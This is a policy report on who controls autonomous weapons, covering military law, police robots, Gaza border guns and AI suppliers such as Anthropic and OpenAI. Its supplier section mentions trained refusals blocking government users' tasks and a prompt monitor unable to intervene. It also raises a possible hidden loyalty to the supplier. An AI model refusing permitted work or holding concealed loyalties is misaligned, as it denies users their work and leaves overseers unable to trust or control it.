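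There is a case for holding a four-star officer accountable for every attack. After a bad strike, it is easy to blame the person closest to it, such as a sergeant who had too little time to stop a drone. A four-star officer has much more influence over how many drones a sergeant must watch, and he can refuse to use a weapon he does not trust. Being accountable would give him good reason to ask about both the sergeant's workload and the weapon's reliability.

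But the bill requires the designated commander to review each case independently before a weapon attacks a target that nobody has authorised, and an officer in Florida cannot do that for hundreds of attacks a night across the Middle East. He could approve whole classes of attack in advance, which the bill seems to permit, but he would know little more about a given attack than the officials who reviewed the weapon. He would also have final authority over every AI weapon in the region, which would concentrate control.

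So the definition assigns responsibility, but to someone too far removed from the attack. It also makes the duty to identify a commander for each attack rather pointless, since the same person would be named for every attack in a region. This suggests that the drafters meant someone lower in rank. A better definition would name the lowest-ranking commander who can launch the weapon, set its limits and call it off, which in the example is the colonel. Her superiors would still be responsible for what they ordered, supplied or failed to stop.

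The colonel's drones might be exempt from the bill's main requirements anyway. The bill exempts defences against incoming munitions if there is no time for a person to authorise each attack and death or serious injury is not foreseeable. The clause then lists "unmanned aircraft systems" without making clear whether they are the threat or the weapon. They are probably meant as the threat, so her drones would qualify as long as no crewed aircraft were likely to come near.

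The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would instead make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The draft largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft lists what a weapon needs: supervision by an operator, a way to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and enough monitoring data for the people in charge. It does not define "appropriate" either.

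| | 2023 directive | HALO Act | Committee's defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; revision overdue or unpublished | Introduced in June 2026 | Not yet law in early December 2026 |
| Who is responsible | Everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon | One designated commander for each attack or class of attacks | Commanders and operators |
| Records | Technology and data that relevant staff can audit | Targeting data, decision logic, actions of operators and commander | Targeting data and logic |
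| Senior review | Before development and before fielding | Similar, but base defences in populated areas lose their exemption | Puts the existing review into law |

If the log omitted the operator's actions, an investigator could not tell whether the sergeant had a chance to stop a bad attack. The committee would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

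In early December, the final defence bill was still unsettled, and it was unclear whether it would include the autonomy rules. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the robotics command in the same draft as a Senate-only provision. If the negotiators drop the autonomy rules as well, the main American standard will remain a directive that the secretary can change.

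### The UN talks

A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. One calls for operating these weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control", and another is that humans must keep responsibility because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles are not binding and do not specify who in the chain should hold which power.

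More than 70 states went further at the group's session in March 2026, supporting a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control" from a weapon's design to its use. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", as the Lieber Institute article reports.

The two phrases could lead to different verdicts on the same operation. An outsider can test control by checking whether the radio link works and whether the sergeant has time to use the stop button. Good faith depends on what the colonel honestly believed when she signed the order. If she took reasonable care but relied on a faulty briefing, she has probably met the American standard, even if nobody could have stopped the drones after midnight.

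American diplomats argue that no single threshold suits every weapon and mission, and that fixed rules would hold back armies whose enemies ignore those rules. They add that the law of war already requires human judgment in telling fighters from civilians, weighing civilian harm against military advantage and taking precautions.

Mako and Al-Thani think the flexible standard may work in short, narrow engagements but doubt that it works when there are very many targets. They cite Lavender, an Israeli system that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as potential targets. Officers reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. These accounts come from anonymous Israeli officers, and the Israeli military disputes their description of the system. If the accounts are accurate, a person approved each strike, but the approval was a weak check. A rule requiring human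 control might not have helped, because those officers already had the power to refuse.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. At their review conference in November 2026, they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Until they agree on one, the talks create no new duties for commanders.

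American allies use wording that falls between the two camps. British policy since 2022 has rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2019, Australia described to the expert group a "system of control" that runs from design and legal review through training and rules of engagement to evaluation after the mission. NATO's 2021 principles for AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility". A British, an Australian and an American officer in one headquarters could each follow national policy and still disagree about whether the sergeant may stay on the loop.

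### Command responsibility

Under the law of war, a court can convict a commander for crimes her subordinates committed, even if she did not order them. This principle, called command responsibility, is much older than these policies.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) is one of two treaties that set out the main rules. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches by people under their control, to suppress and report them where necessary, and to make sure their troops know the law. Under Article 86, a superior is not excused for a subordinate's breach if she knew, or had information that should have led her to conclude, that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it, and she did not take all feasible measures against it.

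Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute (1998), the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be held criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control. Prosecutors must show that the commander knew or should have known about the crime and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or report it to the authorities. They must also show that the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. The United States has not ratified the statute, though its military manual accepts the basic principle of command responsibility.

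The Protocol and the Rome Statute have slightly different tests of knowledge. Suppose a sergeant on the base has been sending drones after civilian aircraft for sport. If a complaint about him was unread in the colonel's inbox, she had information within the meaning of the Protocol. If no complaint reached her because she had told her staff not to bother her with any, the Rome Statute's "should have known" test covers her more clearly than the Protocol does.

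The test of control is whether a commander can actually prevent or punish crimes, and rank alone does not establish that ability. In 2018 appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. One of their reasons was that the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander. A lawyer defending the HALO Act's four-star officer would probably make the same argument.

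Autonomous weapons raise a further problem because both treaties assume a subordinate who commits a crime or breach. If the sergeant deliberately sends a drone at a civilian helicopter and the colonel lets him, the rules apply as they would if he had used a rifle. But if the drone, on its own, mistakes the helicopter for a target, there may be no crime for which to hold the colonel responsible as a commander, because a drone is not a subordinate in law and cannot intend anything.

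Prosecutors would then have to charge the colonel for her own conduct. The Protocol obliges people who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible precautions, but the International Criminal Court normally requires proof of intent and knowledge. Skimming a test report which warned that the drones misread light helicopters at dusk would probably not meet that standard. American military law has a lower threshold, since a court martial can convict an officer of negligent dereliction of duty. Her country may owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty.

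Some lawyers would close the accountability gap by treating the weapon as a subordinate and holding its commander responsible for attacks she should have foreseen and could have stopped. This approach works poorly once the radio link is down, because she can no longer stop an attack. A court would do better to examine her decision to launch, when she could still change the drones' limits or keep them on the ground.

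### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow uses the same difficulty to argue against such weapons altogether. He starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagines a robot that learns from experience and decides to kill soldiers who have surrendered.

Sparrow considers whether to blame the programmers, the commander or the robot when the robot chooses a target badly. The programmers may have warned the buyer that this could happen, and they cannot predict what the robot will learn. The commander who sent it did not choose the target, and blaming her becomes less fair the more the robot decides for itself. Blaming the robot is no use because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. He therefore concludes that using the robot is wrong. He compares the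 robot to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them fully but are too young to bear full responsibility.

Marcus Schulzke replied in 2013 that responsibility need not fall on one person. Developers shape how a weapon behaves, politicians and commanders decide the conditions in which it acts, and each can answer for their own part. This describes the colonel's base well. But responsibility may be divided among so many people that nobody's share is large enough to justify punishment, especially if the engineers work for a company in another country.

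In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared weapons with engineering projects such as bridges. If engineers build a bridge to a reasonable standard and a freak storm destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame. Officials could likewise decide how often a weapon may wrongly kill, and be held responsible for setting that rate properly. This requires someone to choose the rate and test weapons against it. The 2023 directive requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it sets no thresholds itself.

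Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons without proof of fault. Victims would no longer need to find a guilty officer to be compensated, and the cost would give governments a reason to buy safer weapons. The proposal would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to be held responsible.

Weapons under full human control also leave gaps in accountability. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Humans identified the target, approved the attack and fired the guns. The Pentagon disciplined sixteen service members and brought no criminal charges, because its investigators found that those involved had not known the building was a hospital.

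Sparrow's argument is strongest against a weapon that keeps learning and searches for targets over a wide area for days, and weaker against the colonel's six-hour order. If one of her drones hits a helicopter, investigators can ask what she had been told about the drones' errors, why she put the sergeant on the loop, and whose job it was to keep other aircraft away.

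## Who controls armed robots and automated guns in policing and border security?

The law of war lets armed forces attack certain people and things because of what they are, so the colonel could permit attacks on a whole class of targets hours in advance. Under the same law, a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter who is asleep. Police may not shoot a murderer in his sleep. Under the UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990), they may kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that officers may not use deadly force on a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to believe he poses a threat of death or serious injury to somebody.

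The test concerns what one person is doing at one moment, so police can hardly authorise lethal force in advance. A chief can decide who may send an armed robot, but an order to shoot anyone who enters a car park after midnight would be unlawful even if the machine followed it perfectly. An autonomous weapon would have to determine whether a stranger is about to kill someone, which is much harder than telling a drone from a helicopter.

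The chain of command also differs. An American police chief usually answers to a mayor or city manager, and a sheriff to the voters. In many other countries the chain ends with an interior minister. Private guards answer to their company and, through a contract, to its client. They mostly have no more right to use force than anyone else. Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, offers schools drones with pepper spray. Its own pilots, who don't work for the local police chief, fly them from Austin.

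People who face police weapons are often citizens of the state that uses them, so they can sue the city or vote out the mayor, while Palestinians near the Gaza fence cannot vote in Israeli elections.

### Dallas, 2016

In July 2016, a gunman named Micah Johnson shot dead five police officers in Dallas. Police killed him after a 45-minute gun battle and two hours of negotiations, according to Government Fleet. They attached an explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge. *San Francisco to Allow Police to Use Robots with Lethal Force* describes this as the first known case of American police using a robot to kill.

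The robot was remotely operated, not autonomous. Officers chose the target, steered the robot and detonated the explosive. David Brown, the police chief, said afterwards that he had approved the plan, which his officers had improvised in about twenty minutes. His main guidance was not to bring the building down. Brown therefore decided to deploy the robot and set what few limits there were, apparently without a policy written for this kind of weapon.

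Government Technology's *San Francisco PD releases draft of robot deadly force policy* notes that police argued they had no other way to engage Johnson. Rushing him would have exposed more officers to his rifle, and he claimed to have planted bombs in the city. If a police sniper could lawfully have shot him, it is hard to see why using a robot should make the killing unlawful. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018.

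Using a robot weakens self-defense as a justification for deadly force. An officer facing a gunman may have to fire at once to survive, but an officer steering a robot from behind a wall can often wait. The danger to other people then has to justify the killing. A bomb is also a crude weapon because nobody can limit its effect once it goes off.

### San Francisco, 2022

San Francisco tried to set rules for police robots in advance because a California law, AB 481, requires police to state what they use their military equipment for (Symon, 2022). Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, amended the draft policy to ban robots from using force against anyone. According to Government Technology, the police department replaced the ban with a sentence that allowed deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and this risk outweighed any other option. Peskin accepted the change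 after police told him that lethal force might sometimes be the only choice.

The board approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November. Under an amendment, only the chief of police, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise a robot to use deadly force. Another amendment required officers to exhaust other kinds of force and de-escalation first, according to Engadget's *San Francisco approves police petition to use robots*. The robots were again remotely operated. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* describes explosive charges that could breach a building or incapacitate a dangerous person, and that could also kill.

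Naming three officers kept the decision away from a sergeant at the scene. But any one of the three could approve a killing alone, whereas shared authorisation would have required at least two of them to agree. The assistant and the deputy also worked for the chief. The rule is best understood as a way to ensure that someone senior was responsible and that the department could reach one of the three in an emergency.

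Even that would probably be too slow. David Lazar, the assistant chief, told supervisors that a robot might help in an attack like the one in Las Vegas in 2017, when a gunman in a hotel killed 60 people at a music festival. That gunman fired for about ten minutes, and the Dallas police needed twice as long just to devise their plan. A prepared robot would be faster, but someone would still have to bring it to the hotel, find the right room and telephone a senior officer. The policy was better suited to a siege like the one in Dallas, where police have more time to consider other options.

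On 6 December, within a week of allowing police to use robots for deadly force, the board reversed itself after a public outcry and barred the practice. Gordon Mar, one of the elected supervisors who changed sides, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022).

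Other American cities can choose differently. A 2018 federal law prohibits flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration allows it. North Dakota has let its police put less lethal weapons, such as tear gas, on drones since 2015. No nationwide rule from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover armed ground robots used by police.

### The guns on the Gaza fence

Israel's military controls the guns that guard the Gaza border fence. The army tested a prototype of the system, called Sentry-Tech, in 2004, according to Defense Update's *Lethal Presence*. The machine guns are mounted on towers every few hundred yards, and soldiers fire them from control rooms after a sensor detects an intruder, according to PBS's *Failure at the Fence*. The soldiers call the system Roeh-Yoreh ("Sees-Fires").

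As the army used them, the guns were remotely operated and not autonomous, although the name and some press reports suggest a gun that acts alone. The Spokesman-Review writes that the towers relied "partly on automation, partly on remote control". The automation helped soldiers find a target and aim. According to Defense Update, the guns turn towards a designated target, and people then decide whether the situation meets the rules of engagement.

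TRT World quotes the journalist Barbara Opall-Rome, who reported that the weapons' designers had intended an automated system without human input. But commanders wanted an officer to approve each shot until they trusted the sensors and had thoroughly trained the operators, who were 19 and 20 years old. Cook (2010) likewise reports that operators could fire only if an officer authorised it.

The approval rule seems to have outlasted that trial period. Isabella Sanger, an operator at the Yiftach outpost, told Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost* that she "got clearance" before she fired on 7 October 2023. None of these accounts gives the rank of the officer who could approve firing. During the 2018 protests, snipers at the fence needed permission from as high as the brigade commander, according to Israel Hayom (2018), but the rule for the remote guns may have been different.

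Rotem Horowitz, who monitored cameras at the Re'im base until the spring of 2023, told PBS that besides getting permission, operators had to see a weapon and a threat clearly before they acted. If someone only came close, operators usually fired near the person as a warning.

It is also unclear how many guns one soldier handled. Defense Update says that one operator could run several stations and aim more than one at the same target, but gives no number. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) reports that each soldier at Nahal Oz, another base near the fence, watched three screens with five views apiece. The number of views doesn't show how many guns each soldier controlled. Yiftach's control room had five gun systems and several lookouts on duty.

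### How the guns failed

Putting the observers and the triggers in one room made the system faster. Previously, observers had to pass each target to other units, and the target had often vanished by the time anyone could shoot. But the change also meant that attackers could disable all of a control room's guns at once by cutting off that room.

On 7 October, Hamas attacked both the gun towers and a control room. Drones dropped explosives on the towers while fighters fired rocket-propelled grenades at cameras and communication masts. PBS verified videos of attacks on at least two of the gun towers. Dany Tirza, a retired colonel who once headed the army's fence administration, told PBS that the area's whole command system depended on a single control system, which the attackers cut. *Courage Under Fire* (Halevy, 2023) recounts that attackers broke into the control room at Nahal Oz and killed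 observers and commanders at their posts.

Accounts differ on how much damage the drones did. Security experts who analysed the footage for an article in The Spokesman-Review concluded that more than 100 remotely operated drones had taken out watchtowers. A source told Israel Hayom (2025) that Hamas's suicide drones did not significantly damage the defences along the fence. The two claims may concern different aircraft, because a suicide drone crashes into its target, while the drones in the PBS footage dropped bombs. Halevy, a retired colonel who now runs a company that equips control rooms, says the explosives disrupted some of the guns and observers used the rest. PBS footage shows one gun firing on fighters near Kissufim.

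The guns were thus partly disabled. When Sanger arrived at the Yiftach control room, colleagues told her that all five systems were down. She tested them anyway, found one working camera, fired a trial round and later killed attackers who were escaping towards Gaza. A usable gun had gone unused because her colleagues believed it was broken, which is a good argument for the American directive's rule that controls must show an operator the weapon's status.

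The Jerusalem Post reports that the army had rejected proposals to replace the outdated machine guns as too expensive, but better guns might not have stopped the attack. One senior officer said the fence was meant to delay attackers by only fifteen minutes, and Tirza told PBS that it was built to stop a few intruders, not an army.

Guns set to fire by themselves when the link fails could have kept shooting at the mass assault on 7 October after the control rooms stopped responding. By that afternoon, though, a gun that fired at anyone crossing the fence would also have endangered hostages whom Hamas was taking into Gaza. A cut cable or a storm can also break the link when there is no attack, and the guns could then fire on farmers near the fence.

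### The same gun under different law

Moving a remote gun can change the rules for firing it. A United Nations commission of inquiry treats the West Bank operations it examined as law enforcement, governed by human rights law, and operations in Gaza as the conduct of hostilities, governed by the law of war. Israel's Army Radio reported, according to Middle East Eye, that the army was preparing to bring its Sees-Fires guns to West Bank checkpoints. On the commission's view, an operator who moved from the Gaza fence to one of those checkpoints could no longer shoot a person for belonging to an enemy force.

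*Israel deploys remote controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) reports that Israel had already installed other remote-controlled guns in the West Bank, which fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. These weapons fit the law enforcement rules better than a heavy machine gun does, but soldiers may use force more often when a system makes it safe and easy for them.

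The line between the two bodies of law was also disputed at the Gaza border fence. In 2018 human rights groups asked Israel's High Court to declare the army's rules for firing on protesters unlawful. Bob (2018) reports in *Israel admits it revised approach to open fire during Gaza border crisis* that the state told the court it had adjusted its approach in recent weeks. The court rejected the petition, but the case made the government explain and defend its rules in public.

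In June 2026 the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights said that Israel had deployed 23 cranes with machine guns and cameras inside Gaza itself, some of them remotely operated (The New Arab, *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel*, 2026). The centre says it has documented deaths and injuries from their fire on civilian areas.

### South Korea's sentry gun

Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun, for South Korea's border with the North. Published accounts say that a soldier can fire it or that it can fire fully automatically, but the company denies that it has an automatic firing mode. According to Lawfare, Samsung said in 2007 that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 a company spokesman said the robots could watch an area automatically but could not fire automatically at people or objects they detected.

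Lawfare concludes that outsiders cannot be sure whether South Korea's border guns have an autonomous mode, and adds that neither the company nor South Korea could admit to one if it existed. The Los Angeles Times lists the guns among remotely controlled weapons, which probably best describes their ordinary use but does not settle whether the software can also operate autonomously.

The chain of command depends largely on who can switch such a mode on. An officer keeps control if the mode needs a physical key that he holds, but if it needs only a software setting, control passes to whoever has access to the software. With a software setting, a visitor also could not tell which mode the gun was in by looking at it.

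### Homeland Security's waiver

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose agencies include the border and immigration services, governs its use of AI through Directive 139-08. MeriTalk reports that a 2026 revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS". To grant a waiver, the officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons. A waiver cannot override the law, regulations or governmentwide policy.

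The directive still forbids staff to rely solely on AI output for an arrest, search or seizure. Since the waiver covers prohibited uses, the officer could apparently lift that ban too, but agents would still need the legal grounds that the Constitution requires. The January 2025 version also prohibited "unlawful or improper" large-scale surveillance with AI, according to CDO Magazine. If that wording remains, a waiver could permit surveillance that the department had considered improper, but not surveillance that the law forbids.

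The revision also narrows when human oversight is required. The earlier version required oversight of any AI that affected safety or rights, and of AI used for significant or final decisions. The new one requires it for "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on matters such as civil rights or safety. A program that only suggests where to send a patrol might no longer be covered.

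None of this authorises an armed robot or lets the chief AI officer order anyone to use force, a power that agency commanders keep. But the officer can remove a restriction on the tools those commanders use. The officer must coordinate with other officials, but they may not be able to veto the decision.

### Soldiers on home soil

American law usually keeps soldiers out of police work. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The 1878 act does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command. It punishes the person who uses the forces, so it would probably apply to a colonel who sent military drones to chase looters, even if nobody was steering the drones.

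The Insurrection Act is the main exception. It lets the President send troops in three situations:

- a state asks for help against an insurrection
- resistance or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts
- violence or conspiracy deprives people of constitutional rights that their state fails to protect, or obstructs federal law

The President decides whether one of these situations exists. He must issue a proclamation ordering the people involved to disperse, but he does not need a vote in Congress. The act sets no time limit. In 1827 the Supreme Court treated a similar presidential decision as conclusive, but judges can still examine what the troops do once they arrive. In 1992, at the request of California's governor, George H. W. Bush used the act to send troops to Los Angeles during riots.

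President Trump relied on a different statute in 2025 when he took control of National Guard troops in California and Illinois. A federal judge found that the troops' work in Los Angeles had violated the Posse Comitatus Act, and the government appealed. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused for the time being to let the Illinois deployment go ahead, because the government had not identified a law that allowed the military to enforce the law there. The ruling makes the Insurrection Act more important. The President alone decides whether to invoke that Act, which would matter greatly if a President tried to seize power with domestic forces.

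Invoking the act allows soldiers to police American cities, but they must still respect the constitutional limits on deadly force. They therefore could not extend the colonel's six-hour authorisation to people and would have to make a judgment about each person, as the police do.

Federal law lets the military lend equipment to police but generally bars military personnel from taking a direct part in searches, seizures and arrests. If a police department borrows a robot and its own officers drive it, the police chief decides what it does.

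## How much control do the companies that supply the AI keep?

Police and military commanders who use AI-operated equipment depend on the companies that supply it. These companies are outside the chain of command and cannot order an attack, but they influence what the software will do, and some can stop it working.

Suppose the colonel's staff use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to sort radar reports and suggest which objects the drones should attack. The model runs in a distant data centre, and the base connects to it by satellite. Its suppliers could affect the night's operation in five ways.

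| Means of control | When it works | Can the customer remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Agreed beforehand; they bind the staff during an operation, but the software may not enforce them | Yes, by renegotiating or changing supplier |
| Refusals trained into the model | Built in beforehand; they take effect during an operation, when a request triggers one | Seldom without the supplier, unless the customer may retrain the model |
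| Hosting and access | During an operation: whoever runs the servers can suspend an account | Yes, by running the model on its own servers |
| Software updates | Usually beforehand; also during an operation if the system accepts remote updates | It can test, delay or refuse them, but then keeps an ageing version |
| Communications links | During an operation, at once | Only with a second link or equipment that works without one |

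### What a supplier can do after delivery

The best public evidence comes from a lawsuit over Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Pentagon has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), only the contract limited military use. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model, and it could not alter the model or shut it down once it was deployed. A built-in monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not read the scores.

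If the colonel's staff broke the contract, Anthropic would probably not find out. To change how the model behaved, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies would test before anyone used it. The cloud companies are also suppliers, and whoever runs the servers can usually shut the servers down.

Trained refusals last longer than contract terms because they are part of the model itself. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix this. A health agency can wait for such a fix, but the colonel would need it before the authorisation expires at 04:00.

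A customer can test a model for refusals in advance, but testers find only the refusals that their questions trigger. A hidden loyalty to the supplier would be even harder to find. A customer that has the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and permission to change them can also retrain the model to refuse less.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

From the start, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted this for some time. It gave the company a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and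 that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. That phrase is broad, since signing a launch order already counts as involvement. But the denial suggests that the two sides were arguing less about any planned operation than about who should set the limits. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use. An Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes his demand as covering any use "the Pentagon deemed lawful", which would let the Pentagon make the first judgment about legality.

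One exchange came close to giving the company a role in an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a usage limit. He described this as "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The federal district court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage limits themselves. Both descriptions have some basis, since Anthropic was offering to relax a limit, but an officer who had to call the company before acting would reasonably feel that it was approving the action.

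On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, while acknowledging that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

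The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The formal supply chain risk designation followed in early March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

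### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. The second wording is broader, which helps explain why Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

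Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. By then the government no longer relied on its earlier claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed systems.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, to government users' tasks that these restrictions had blocked, and to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. (Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.) The law depends "on what Anthropic does,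 not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

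The courts agreed more on the technical facts than on the law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that in the Washington case the government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, although every AI company trains its models. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

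On 18 November, the government asked the full D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Anthropic's request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case. Unless the court reverses the ruling, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though other agencies may still buy it.

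The military kept using Claude after the talks failed. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities". He also said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider ban than the two limits described in the California ruling.

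### What other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The contract language it published permits use for all lawful purposes, but bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, the company added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted lawful use as the standard for classified work, and Google reportedly did so in April. The reported terms state that Google's AI is not intended for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but they give Google no right to veto lawful operations.

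OpenAI's weapons clause depends on policy, so it might restrict very little if Hegseth dropped the 2023 directive's rule on human judgment. Anthropic's limits would not have changed with the policy.

But OpenAI may have kept more technical control. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that it operates, with cleared OpenAI staff involved. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". Whether he was right depends on whether OpenAI may block a request that the Pentagon considers lawful, which is unclear from the published extracts. If it may, OpenAI has more control over the daily use of its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, even though OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording.

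### Starlink in Ukraine

The clearest wartime example of a private owner affecting operations is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. SpaceX switched it on in Ukraine in February 2022 at the Ukrainian government's request, and Ukrainian troops soon depended on it to coordinate units and fly drones.

Musk himself has confirmed that in 2022 he refused a request from Ukrainian officials to extend Starlink, which did not work near occupied Crimea. Ukraine wanted to attack Russian warships at the Crimean port of Sevastopol with explosive sea drones guided over Starlink. Musk later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones.

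Other accounts are disputed. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally stated that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea as the attack approached. Musk denied this, and Isaacson issued a correction saying the coverage had already been off. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had cut service in parts of southern Ukraine, including areas of Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. Troops reportedly lost contact with each other and with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and no public record shows which account is correct.

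Declining to extend a service is milder than cutting it off, provided the customer knows where coverage ends. According to Isaacson's correction, the Ukrainians had believed that coverage reached Crimea. For a crew that unknowingly steers a sea drone out of coverage, the effect is the same as if the supplier had cut off the service.

The Pentagon confirmed in 2023 that it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine. A contract gives the buyer grounds for complaint and perhaps compensation, but the company can still disconnect the terminals, and only a second link from another supplier would then keep users online.

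### Who should set the limits?

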